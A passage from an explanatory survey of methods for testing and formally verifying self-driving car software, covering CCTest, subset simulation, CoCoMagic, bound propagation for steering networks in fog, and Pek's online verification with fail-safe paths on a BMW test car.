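CCTest calculates the most difficult situation in which safe driving is still possible, whereas an automatic search can produce crashes that no driver could have avoided. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) applied it to four end-to-end models in CARLA in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, running closed-loop tests that included perception.

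They first measured how quickly each model brakes and accelerates. InterFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, needs 1.9 metres to stop from 4 metres per second and 2.3 metres to stop from 5, its top speed. Suppose a car driven by InterFuser is about to join a main road at 4 metres per second and is 1.9 metres from the point where the roads meet, so it can still stop and wait. A second car, also driven by InterFuser, is approaching on the main road at 5 metres per second.

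If the first car accelerates, it reaches the main road in about 0.38 seconds. The second car covers 5 × 0.38 = 1.9 metres in that time and then needs 2.3 metres to stop. The smallest safe gap is therefore

1.9 + 2.3 = 4.2 metres.

The first car also needs about 2.3 metres of clear road beyond the junction, in case a car is stopped there. Li and colleagues tested gaps above and below the calculated limit and ran each test five times.

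With at least 40 metres of clear road ahead, InterFuser usually waited when the gap was 4.2 metres, though it sometimes pulled out and hit the other car. At 7.5 metres it pulled out, and the other car ran into it in 64 of 65 runs. At 10 metres it merged safely every time. The calculation assumes that the other car brakes the instant InterFuser has merged, and a delay of two-thirds of a second would be enough to explain the crashes at 7.5 metres. But InterFuser had to give way and had room to stop, so pulling out was a mistake in any case.

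This study comes closest to answering the engineers' question about end-to-end design, because the researchers had already used CCTest on four modular systems, including Apollo and Autoware. Both kinds of system had accidents and broke traffic rules at junctions. Three of the four end-to-end models never changed lanes, even with plenty of room, whereas Autoware was the only overcautious modular system. LMDrive, which is built on a large language model, sometimes turned right when its route went straight on, and ended up on the pavement. All four end-to-end models failed at least one test after passing a harder version of it, but Apollo was the only modular system to do so. The end-to-end models had top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 metres per second, so these results are weak evidence about commercial systems.

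CCTest can also miss simple faults. InterFuser and MILE, another end-to-end model, did well when a light turned yellow as they approached, because they usually crossed in time. Only an additional check showed that they also drove through lights that were already red.

The Volvo engineers considered CCTest highly valuable and close to their own work. They said differences between systems are clearest near the limit, for example when only emergency braking would prevent a crash.

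### Subset simulation: one in a million in six steps

Unlike AutoFuzz and CCTest, importance sampling estimates how often a car would crash in traffic, but it works well only if the tester can predict which actions are dangerous. Subset simulation gradually approaches rare events such as crashes.

As an invented example, suppose a car that is following another crashes in one drive out of a million. A tester runs 1,000 scenarios drawn from ordinary traffic and sorts them by the smallest gap between the cars. The worst 100 all have gaps below 12 metres, so the probability of such a gap is about 0.1. The tester then generates variations of those 100 until there are 1,000 scenarios with gaps below 12 metres, and finds the smaller gap that the worst 100 of these fall below.

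| Step | Smallest gap in the worst tenth | Probability in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 12 m | 0.1 |
| 2 | Below 8 m | 0.01 |
| 3 | Below 5 m | 0.001 |
| 4 | Below 3 m | 0.0001 |
| 5 | Below 1 m | 0.00001 |
| 6 | Crash | 0.000001 |

The estimate is the product of the six conditional probabilities:

P(crash) = P(gap < 12) × P(gap < 8, given gap < 12) × … × P(crash, given gap < 1) = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

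A technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo keeps the variations as common, relative to one another, as they are in ordinary traffic. It changes a scenario slightly, for instance by making the car in front brake harder. If the new version is half as common in traffic as the old one, the algorithm accepts it half the time. It also rejects any version whose gap is above the current limit, and counts the old scenario again instead.

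The six steps take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 simulations. If the scenarios in each step were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need more than 18 million simulations to reach the same accuracy. Variations of the same scenario resemble one another, so the real error is larger.

The method relies on near misses leading towards crashes. If a car keeps a comfortable gap from everyone it detects but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian, the early steps may discard the scenarios closest to that failure. The narrow range of speeds at which LBC hit the hidden pedestrian would cause the same problem.

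Song and colleagues describe a version by Ji and colleagues (2025), who learned the probabilities from recordings of cars following one another. This method treats the driving system as a black box, so testers do not need its code. The Volvo engineers already used similar techniques and said the main limitation was the number of parameters in a scenario.

### CoCoMagic: comparing two versions

After retraining a network, engineers want to know which situations it now handles differently. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, a tool that searches for these situations.

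Like DeepTest, it uses metamorphic testing, but it alters whole scenarios rather than single pictures. One of its 11 rules is that a car should slow down if the tester adds a pedestrian in front of it. Another is that a car steering around an obstacle should steer the same way if the obstacle's speed changes. The tool runs the original and altered scenarios with both versions of the driving system and measures how badly each version breaks the rule. The search tries to maximise

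difference = |violation by the new version − violation by the old version|,

where a version that obeys the rule scores zero. If the old version slows for the added pedestrian and the new one speeds up, the difference is large. If both speed up equally, the difference is zero, so the tool ignores a fault that both versions share. It also keeps cases in which the new version is better, and engineers have to separate improvements from new faults.

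CoCoMagic evolves two collections at once, one of scenarios and one of alterations. It scores each scenario by its best result with any alteration it has been paired with, and scores each alteration the same way. This lets it keep a useful alteration, such as an added pedestrian, and try it in many scenarios.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared the published InterFuser with a version they had retrained on additional simulated data. The tests ran in closed loop in CARLA and included perception. With 500 simulations per search, the average difference between the two versions was 1.55 for CoCoMagic, 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm. CoCoMagic also found more distinct cases, though the genetic algorithm sometimes found more under the strictest definitions of distinct.

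To keep the scenarios realistic, the search penalised those that differed too much from about 800 recorded ones. But those recordings came from InterFuser's own drives in CARLA, so a scenario similar to them may still not resemble real traffic. Some of the rules are also debatable. Under one rule, a car should slow down when rain begins, but InterFuser's top speed is 18 kilometres an hour, which may already be slow enough.

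The tool then summarises its findings as simple rules. One rule was that the retrained version did moderately better when cars on the left were moving at steady speeds and a stationary obstacle stood ahead or to the right. This rule covered 5.74% of the differences. An engineer can use it to decide where to test next, but not to learn why the network changed.

The Volvo engineers gave only initial feedback. They said CoCoMagic could support regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work.

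### What the engineers doubted

The engineers' reactions to some of the other methods show what they were looking for.

| Method | How it makes a test difficult | Engineers' response |
|---|---|---|
| EpiTESTER | Genetic search that temporarily fixes less important parameters | Highly useful for a growing collection of scenarios |
| MARL-OT | Trained simulated drivers cooperate to create danger | Highly relevant to closed-loop testing |
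| Adversarial T-shirt | A printed pattern on a pedestrian's clothes misleads the model | Highly relevant |
| MORLOT and MOEQT | Software changes the surroundings during a run so that the car breaks requirements | Scenarios may be unrealistic |
| UniAda | The same pixel noise is present in every video frame | Unclear whether a real camera would record it |
| SafeMVDrive | Generated video shows near-crashes from several cameras | Promising, but with too many components to adopt easily |
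| STCLocker | Several self-driving cars block one another | Less urgent than collisions |

The engineers mostly preferred methods that started from real traffic data or kept the scenarios plausible. The T-shirt fits this pattern because they had seen ordinary clothing blend into the background and make the perception system miss a pedestrian partly or completely. They had no comparable experience with UniAda's pixel noise.

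They also worried about the number of parameters. Some of the scenarios that Zhong and colleagues searched had 26. Testing only a high and a low value for each would require 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations, which would take 85 years on one simulator at 40 seconds each. EpiTESTER helps by ignoring less important parameters, but it can then miss a fault that depends on one of them.

Methods with many stages were another problem. SafeMVDrive uses one model to choose the most dangerous vehicle, others to generate its path and another to turn the scene into video. A company would have to connect all these models to its own tools.

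Finally, the engineers asked for a common framework for comparing methods. AutoFuzz counts violations, CCTest finds the gap at which a system fails, subset simulation estimates a probability and CoCoMagic scores a difference, so a company cannot tell from their published results which to adopt. Even when methods are tested on the same system, the comparison can favour the inventor's own method. AutoFuzz found the largest number of different violations, which it was designed to do, but some of its rivals were designed to find the most severe ones.

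### A wider survey

One company's priorities may not be typical, but the Volvo engineers' high ratings for credible simulation and complete testing match two of the demands in the wider survey by Liao and colleagues: a smaller simulation gap and better test criteria.

The two groups differ on rare cases, which come first among the survey's seven demands but received one of the two lowest ratings from the Volvo engineers. The survey also found demand for better defences against attacks and for testing cars that communicate with one another, neither of which the 12 Volvo questions cover.

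This may be partly because the survey's respondents came mostly from research institutes. Liao and colleagues sent 5,200 emails, kept 90 of the 206 responses, and added 10 from people they already knew. The Volvo ratings came from five people, who may have thought the question about complete testing already covered rare cases. Neither study can establish what the industry as a whole needs, but their agreement on simulation and test criteria is more convincing than either result alone.

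### How much testing is enough

The one paper on completeness presents SAFR-AV, a method by Pathrudkar and colleagues (2023). It divides driving into skills such as changing lanes, finds examples of each in recorded traffic, and learns how parameters such as speed and gap vary together. Drivers usually leave larger gaps at higher speeds, so software that drew speed and gap separately would generate many unrealistic cases, such as cars driving two metres apart at motorway speed.

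The Volvo engineers found this highly relevant to their own work, but four questions remained open:

- What should the target for coverage be?
- How much coverage can a company realistically achieve?
- How can it measure coverage in a meaningful way?
- What would a given level of coverage say about completeness and safety?

The coverage a developer reports can depend heavily on the measure used. If an ODD is described by ten conditions, such as rain, light and traffic density, with five levels each, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. Fewer than 50 well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels, such as heavy rain with darkness, so the developer could report 100% coverage of pairs. The same tests cover about 0.0005% of all combinations, and would probably miss a fault that appears only when heavy rain, darkness and dense traffic occur together.

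Testing every combination would still leave gaps, because each level contains many different situations. Two scenarios with heavy rain, darkness and dense traffic can differ in the speed of the car in front, and a difference of 1 metre per second determined whether LBC hit a pedestrian.

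## A steering network in fog: proving limits on its output

A car may fail at a speed or fog density between the values tested, however closely those values are spaced. Formal verification can cover every value in a range. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied it to four small end-to-end steering networks in the CARLA simulator. They calculated how far fog, night or low sun could shift each network's steering, and compared the results with closed-loop drives. Both the proofs and the drives included perception.

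### Calculating a bound

The method, bound propagation, starts with a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, a range that the network's values cannot leave. The networks consist mostly of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a toy network with two such units and one input, s, between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(2s − 1) + ReLU(1 − s).

The output falls from 1 to 0.5 as s rises from 0 to 0.5, then returns to 1, so its true range is 0.5 to 1.

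The simplest form of bound propagation, interval arithmetic, treats each unit separately. Since 2s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second unit does too, so the bound on y is 0 to 2. This is correct but loose, because y could reach 2 only if s were 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second.

Splitting the range of s into pieces tightens the bound. When s is between 0 and 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs between 0.5 and 1, so their sum is between 0.5 and 1. When s is between 0.5 and 1, the first outputs between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their sum is between 0 and 1.5. The overall bound must contain both ranges, so it runs from 0 to 1.5.

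| Method | Bound on y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, one piece | 0 to 2 |
| Interval arithmetic, two pieces | 0 to 1.5 |
| Interval arithmetic, four pieces | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| CROWN, one piece | 0 to 1 |
| CROWN, two pieces | 0.5 to 1 (exact) |

CROWN, the algorithm that Ghalan and colleagues used, bounds each unit's output with two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. As s goes from 0 to 1, the first unit's output never rises above the line s. The second unit's input is never negative, so its output is exactly 1 − s. Adding the two gives y ≤ s + (1 − s) = 1, which is the true maximum. The s cancels because the lines express both outputs in terms of the same input.

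For the minimum, CROWN needs a line below the first unit. Its usual choices, 0 and 2s − 1, both give y ≥ 0. If the tester splits the range at 0.5, each unit is either always on or always off within each piece, so the lines and the bound are exact. A refinement, α-CROWN, searches for a better lower line instead. Ghalan and colleagues found that it took far longer and gained almost nothing on their networks, so they used plain CROWN and split each range into 16 pieces.

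The bounds loosen with each layer. Deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of units, so the researchers used more units per layer rather than more layers.

### Describing fog with one number

Most proofs about image networks cover a pixel ball (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*). The ball contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, as in adversarial training.

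Pixel balls are suitable for modelling faint noise but not the darkening at night. If night darkens some pixels by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ball needs a radius of at least 0.4. It then also contains images that no camera would record, in which each pixel is lighter or darker by up to 0.4 independently of its neighbours. A ball that large can even contain an image of a different digit, since Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found two test images only 0.33 apart in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. A network could therefore fail such a test even if it handled every real night image correctly.

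*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) introduced an extra layer in front of the network that converts a few meaningful numbers, such as a change in lighting, into pixel values. Existing software can then calculate a bound over those numbers. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) used an extra layer that takes a single brightness value as input and adds it to every pixel. One calculation covers all brightness changes up to a chosen limit and can also include a little pixel noise.

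Fog and night are harder to express as a formula, so Ghalan and colleagues used the simulator. At each camera position they rendered one clear frame and one degraded frame, then blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

A pixel with a brightness of 0.2 in clear air and 0.7 in fog has a brightness of 0.45 at s = 0.5. The value of s sets the brightness of every pixel, so the software has to consider a range of values for one number rather than for thousands.

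The researchers had first tried a standard physical formula for fog. It reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well (R² = 0.848), but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They also considered the real photographs in ACDC, but the clear and foggy ones come from separate drives, so the viewpoint changes along with the weather. They left out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element.

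### How much steering error fits in a lane

The simulated lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 metres wide including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has (3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres to spare on each side.

To turn this distance into a steering limit, suppose the car travels at speed v, has a wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) and steers at an angle that is wrong by Δδ radians. Its heading drifts by about vΔδ/L radians per second, so after t seconds it points vΔδt/L radians off course. It then moves sideways at v times that angle. Adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives

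offset = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

The car drives at 8.94 metres per second (20 miles an hour) and has a wheelbase of 3.005 metres. The researchers set T, the time for which a steering error persists, to 1.85 seconds. The largest error that keeps the car in its lane is then

Δδ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians,

or 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the limit is 0.84 / 70 = 0.0120. It would be four times smaller at 40 miles an hour with the same T.

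A larger error lasting one frame is harmless, so the researchers compared this limit with an average over the route. They had first judged networks by the worst single frame, but that rejected some that drove well. At each of P camera positions, they took the difference between the network's steering on the degraded frame and on the clear one. The proof succeeds if the average difference stays between −0.0120 and +0.0120 for every choice of strengths, including a different strength at each position.

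On one of the two roads, P was 133, with about 14 metres between positions. Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each position would make 10¹³³ combinations, which nobody could drive or sample. But the average is highest when the difference at every position is highest, so a program can search each position separately, which takes only 1,330 runs of the network. Unlike this search, the proof also covers all the strengths between those ten.

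### Comparing proofs with drives

The researchers used two CARLA maps, one of a highway loop and one of an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained a large network to copy a lane-following program, then trained two smaller networks to copy the large one.

| Road | Training conditions | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear | 5,152 |
| Highway | Clear, fog, night and low sun | 15,456 |
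| Arterial | Clear | 50,944 |
| Arterial | Clear, fog, night and low sun | 101,888 |

The smaller networks were meant to make the calculation feasible, but the largest has almost as many units as the network it copied, which has about 107,000. Each proof took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as simulating one case.

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The table leaves out the four clear-weather cases. The proof compares each frame with its clear-weather version, so the difference in those cases is zero by definition.

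| Road and training | Condition | Greatest distance from lane centre | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | Succeeded |
| Highway, clear only | Night | Left the lane | Failed |
| Highway, clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Failed |
| Highway, all conditions | Fog | 0.11 m | Succeeded |
| Highway, all conditions | Night | 0.26 m | Succeeded |
| Highway, all conditions | Low sun | 0.16 m | Succeeded |
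| Arterial, clear only | Fog | Left the lane | Failed |
| Arterial, clear only | Night | Left the lane | Failed |
| Arterial, clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Failed |
| Arterial, all conditions | Fog | 0.59 m | Failed |
| Arterial, all conditions | Night | 0.30 m | Failed |
| Arterial, all conditions | Low sun | 0.67 m | Succeeded |

The proof and the drive agree in 10 of the 12 cases, including all six on the highway. The highway results are weaker evidence because the researchers chose the averaging rule on that road and fitted T to the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane there. They used the same rule and the same T on the arterial, where four of six cases agree.

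In both disagreements, the proof failed but the car stayed in its lane. No single strength of fog or night takes the average beyond the limit in these cases. But if the strength changes from one position to the next, the average can reach 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The researchers found specific strengths that produce these values, so the proof would have failed even with a tighter bound. The simulator applies fog evenly along the road, so such a combination cannot be tested in a drive. Real fog forms patches, but to exceed the limit they would have to push the steering the same way at nearly every position.

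A successful proof also doesn't imply a comfortable margin. The arterial network for which the proof succeeded in low sun reached the 0.67-metre limit there, but it stayed within 0.30 metres of the centre at night, when the proof failed.

### The fog that failed at 41% strength

The arterial network trained only on clear images had a larger average steering shift at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun than at full strength, so a check at full strength alone would have missed that it exceeded the limit. In fog, the average shift was 0.69 times the limit at full strength and 1.01 times the limit at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60.

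The car left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and in full-strength low sun, although the criterion predicted that it would stay in its lane in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues say that the intermediate strengths explain the failures, but they can't, because the laps used only full strength. The prediction also failed on the highway for the clear-trained network in low sun, where no strength exceeded the limit.

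Averaging over the road is a more likely explanation. About three-quarters of the arterial is straight. A network that steered correctly on the straights but was wrong by 2.8 times the limit in the bends would have an average error of only 0.7 times the limit, yet the car could leave its lane in the first bend. Errors to the left and right also cancel out in the average. The proof may therefore have reached the right verdict in these cases for the wrong reason.

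Nobody has driven the network at the intermediate strengths, and the researchers leave that to future work. It is also unclear what a drive in "41% fog" should look like, because blending a clear image with a foggy one does not produce an image of thinner fog. In the standard physical model, fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. The next table gives an invented example of how far fog shifts a pixel from its clear colour towards plain grey.

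| Distance of object | Full fog | Fog half as dense | Blend at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 39% | 22% | 20% |
| 60 m | 95% | 78% | 48% |

The blend is about right for near objects but leaves distant lane markings far too clear. A blend of day and night gives a half-lit road with half-bright headlights, which is not what a camera records at dusk. A network could fail on the blend but work in real thin fog, or the reverse.

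The figure of 1.01 also depends on T. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of T, so changing T from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would reduce 1.01 to 0.99. Ghalan and colleagues show that all the highway verdicts stay the same over a range of T values that includes 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time. The arterial results are less stable. At 1.5 seconds, the fog result falls to 0.66, and the two combinations for which the proofs failed fall below 0.8. The low-sun result stays above the limit, at 1.23.

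Finally, the proof covers only images from camera positions along the route, not those from a car that has drifted. The researchers account for drift only through T.

### From collision warnings to images

Proofs about neural networks became practical with Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented in 2017. A ReLU unit is either on or off, and once the software has fixed the state of every unit, the network is a linear formula that is easy to check. Reluplex searches the combinations of on and off states and tries to skip unnecessary ones. In the worst case, each undecided unit doubles the number of combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

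Their main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now settled all 186 questions about these networks, under a time limit of less than two minutes per question.

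The competition also included networks that process images. These are the results of its winner, α,β-CROWN, an extended version of CROWN:

| Network | What can vary | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of the YOLOv2 object detector, for images of 52 by 52 pixels | Every pixel, slightly | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | Every pixel, slightly | 0 | 36 | 9 |
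| Generator of camera images joined to a distance estimator, with up to 68 million weights | 5 numbers that control the image | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16, a classifier of general photographs with 138 million weights | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

For the YOLO network, a proof shows that at least one box still detects the same object under any noise within the ball. In 36 of 45 traffic-sign cases, the tool found an altered image that the network misread, and it did not prove any of the networks robust for even one image. These are poor results for the networks, but a definite counterexample is useful to an engineer.

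VGG16 has slightly more weights than UniAD, so the number of weights alone doesn't rule out a proof. The range of images matters at least as much. If the pixels barely change, most ReLU units stay on or stay off across the whole range, and the software can treat them exactly, as it did in the toy network after the cut at 0.5. A wider range leaves more units that could be either on or off.

Engineers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, or about 3%, in every pixel. It classified 57% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust for only 35%. With changes of up to 2/255, the figures for a similar network were 84% and 66%. Both networks sorted small pictures into ten classes, a far easier task than finding pedestrians in traffic.

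The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produces it. The organisers marked one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, another leading tool, as wrong or unsupported. ACT, a tool that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 questions about a pair of small image networks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The creators of that benchmark had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Good tools are becoming easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second, took two months to write with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

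### Including the camera in the proof

To prove something about a moving car, the verification software has to calculate how the car's steering changes the next image. The equivalent calculation is manageable for a network that receives positions and speeds instead of images. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives safety proofs for a neural controller that drives straight along a simulated highway. The proofs hold for a trip of any length, provided the other cars behave as the mathematical model allows.

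If the car uses a camera, the proof also needs a model of how images depend on the car's position. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) lists the simplifications researchers have used for lane tracking and aircraft landing, such as an approximate description of perception, a smaller network or a formula for how the camera forms an image.

Another option is to replace the camera with a second network that generates the image from the car's position. The software divides the possible positions into cells. For each cell, it bounds the possible images, then the steering, and then the car's position at the next step. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) found that large cells produce a wide range of pixel values and therefore loose bounds on the steering. Its method splits cells based on the effect on the controller's actions.

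*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also lets the generated image vary for a given position. Before attempting a proof, its software simulates many randomly chosen starting points. This step takes little computation and found most of the failures. Similarly, a search over sampled fog strengths could have found the value of 0.41 without a proof. Proof becomes necessary when sampling finds no failures and an engineer wants to know whether any exist.

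Both methods prove properties of a controller that receives generated images. As with tests in world models, someone still has to show that the real camera would produce similar images.

### How close this comes to a real car

None of these proofs covers the complete network of a full-size car on a public road. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes formal verification of end-to-end models as much less developed than benchmark testing. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that formal proofs about object detectors do not yet extend to large models and datasets. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion weights, roughly 70 times as many as VGG16, and has to handle far more than slight noise in a single photograph.

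The nearest examples cover only part of a network. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, worked with a one-tenth-scale car that followed a lane by camera, and verified only the layers after those that process the image. Retraining the network would normally require a new proof, so their method saves the range of values calculated for each layer in the original one. After retraining, it checks whether each layer still maps the previous layer's saved range into its own. If every layer passes, the original conclusion still holds. The layers can be checked in parallel, and in the best case this check took 0.16% of the original proof's time. The method works only if retraining makes small changes to the weights.

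In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) came closest to a carmaker's own software. They examined a standby system that Audi had developed, a network that uses camera images to choose the next point for the car to drive towards. They note that such networks can have millions of neurons, at least ten times as many as the largest network that Ghalan and colleagues verified.

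The researchers wanted to prove that the network never outputs a command to steer far left when the road bends right. Nobody can define "the road bends right" in terms of pixels, so they trained a small additional network to detect it from the activity in one of the main network's last layers. They then asked whether any pattern of activity in that layer could make the small network detect a right-hand bend while the main one output a command to steer far left. The calculation was feasible because it involved only the last few layers.

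The proof succeeded, but it holds only if the small network recognises right-hand bends reliably and the activity stays within the range observed in recordings from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. A monitor in the car would have to raise a warning whenever the activity left that range. Cheng and colleagues also tried, but failed, to prove that the network never outputs a straight path when the road bends right.

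## Checking each planned path before the car follows it

If separate software checks every path before the car follows it, engineers do not have to prove anything about the network that plans the path. They can retrain or replace the network without a new proof. The check needs only the proposed path and a list of the surrounding road users, so its mathematics involves a few moving cars and people instead of the network's millions of weights.

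*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes test drives of an early version at Carnegie Mellon University. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) develops a version that always keeps an escape route ready. It is a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich that BMW helped to fund. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff also described this version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that year. They call the method online verification because the car's computer carries out the proof during the drive.

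### Everywhere the others could go

The software first computes a reachable set for each road user, which contains every position it could reach under stated limits. Suppose a car ahead is moving at 10 metres per second and can speed up or brake by at most 8 metres per second squared. After t seconds it will have travelled between 10t − 4t² and 10t + 4t² metres, or between 6 and 14 metres after one second. If it brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 1.25 seconds.

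| Time from now | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Longest distance at no more than 16.7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6.0 m | 14.0 m | 13.9 m |
| 2 s | 6.3 m | 36 m | 31 m |
| 3 s | 6.3 m | 66 m | 47 m |

The set grows from 8 to 60 metres long in two seconds, and in dense traffic such sets soon cover the whole road. Assumptions based on traffic rules keep them smaller. The last column assumes that drivers exceed a limit of 50 kilometres an hour by at most 20%, the margin in Pek's tests. Pek took other rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which 78 countries have adopted. Under these rules, drivers do not reverse in their lane or move into a lane for oncoming traffic, they keep a safe distance from the self-driving car, and they do not accelerate while it overtakes them.

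The software also allows for measurement error by starting from a range of positions and speeds. Where it has to simplify, it makes the set too large rather than too small. If a programmer forgets a traffic rule, the car therefore becomes more cautious but no less safe.

### Always keeping a way out

A planner typically looks about 10 seconds ahead. Checking all of that against the reachable sets would reject many reasonable paths, so Pek's software checks only the beginning and makes sure that the car can escape afterwards. In each cycle:

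1. The planner proposes an intended path, including the car's speed at each point.
2. The software computes the reachable sets of the other road users.
3. It finds the last moment on the intended path at which the car can still avoid all of them by braking or swerving.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe path that stays clear of every reachable set. The path must end in a state in which the car can remain safe, such as standing outside a junction or following another car at a safe distance.
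5. If this succeeds in time, the car may follow the intended path up to that moment. If not, it follows the fail-safe path from the previous cycle.

A car may still be able to swerve around an obstacle when it is too late to brake. With the settings from Pek's track tests, a car approaching a parked van at 13 metres per second needs 13²/(2 × 4) + 13 × 0.3 ≈ 25 metres to stop, where 4 is the braking limit in metres per second squared and 0.3 is the reaction time in seconds. Moving 3.5 metres sideways at up to 8 metres per second squared takes √(2 × 3.5/8) + 0.3 ≈ 1.24 seconds, during which the car travels 16 metres. If the next lane is free, the car can therefore continue 9 metres past the last point where it could have braked in time.

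A short induction proves that the car stays safe, however good or bad its planner is. The car starts parked, and its first fail-safe path is to stay there. If it has a valid fail-safe path in one cycle, in the next it either receives a new one or uses the old one. The old path is still valid because the earlier reachable sets covered everything that other road users could legally do in the meantime.

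Pek calls the resulting property legal safety, meaning that the car never causes a collision as long as other road users stay within the assumed limits. A road user who exceeds them can still hit the car.

### What ran on a real car

Pek tested the method in several settings, and they support different conclusions.

| Test | Self-driving or test car | Other road users | Did the check control the car? |
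|---|---|---|---|
| 127 track runs | Real BMW 7 Series | Foam dummies, and simulated movement | Yes |
| Three city situations | Simulated | Recorded traffic | Yes, in simulation |
| Commuter drive | Real BMW with a human driver | Real traffic | No, the check ran afterwards on the recording |
| Motorway lane changes | Simulated | About 50 simulated cars | Yes, in simulation |

The track runs took place over two days in August 2018 at a fenced BMW site near Munich, with the car driving at up to 15 metres per second. The car's cameras, radar and lidar had to detect the foam dummies, so these runs included perception. The dummies did not move, and for safety the software simulated all moving traffic.

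In some runs, Pek gave the BMW a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car without reacting, until the fail-safe path took over and stopped the BMW just short of it. In another run, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a simulated pedestrian walking into the road, while a dummy representing her stood beside the lane. The researchers timed her entry to the last moment at which the car could still avoid her, to force a swerve. This run shows that the car can carry out a violent manoeuvre, but not how often it would find one in time.

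In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff report computing times of 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds for these three kinds of test. They also report that the car remained safe in all 127 runs.

However, the car did not follow its fail-safe paths exactly, and its largest position error was 2.25 metres. During the swerve onto the shoulder, the sideways error reached 0.96 metres, whereas a centred BMW has only 0.67 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. The proof covers the planned path, so a car that strays this far could hit something the plan avoids. Pek acknowledges this and tried building fail-safe paths from a library of 16,000 one-second manoeuvres whose worst deviations had been computed beforehand. In one example, the area the car might cover extended beyond the edge of the road. Pek and Althoff suggest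 enlarging every obstacle by a safety margin, which is simpler but makes narrow gaps unusable.

### A left turn and a man with a phone

For the city tests, Pek recorded real traffic in the Munich area and put a simulated car into the recordings. Each check took 177 milliseconds on average, well within the 600 milliseconds available per cycle. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

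In one recording, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For three seconds, the software could not rule out a collision with an oncoming vehicle before a cyclist had passed, so the fail-safe path stopped the car short of the junction. As soon as the cyclist had gone, the software approved the turn. Pek then repeated the test with a planner that ignored all other road users. The car still turned safely, though it braked at up to 6 metres per second squared and waited at the junction for almost two seconds.

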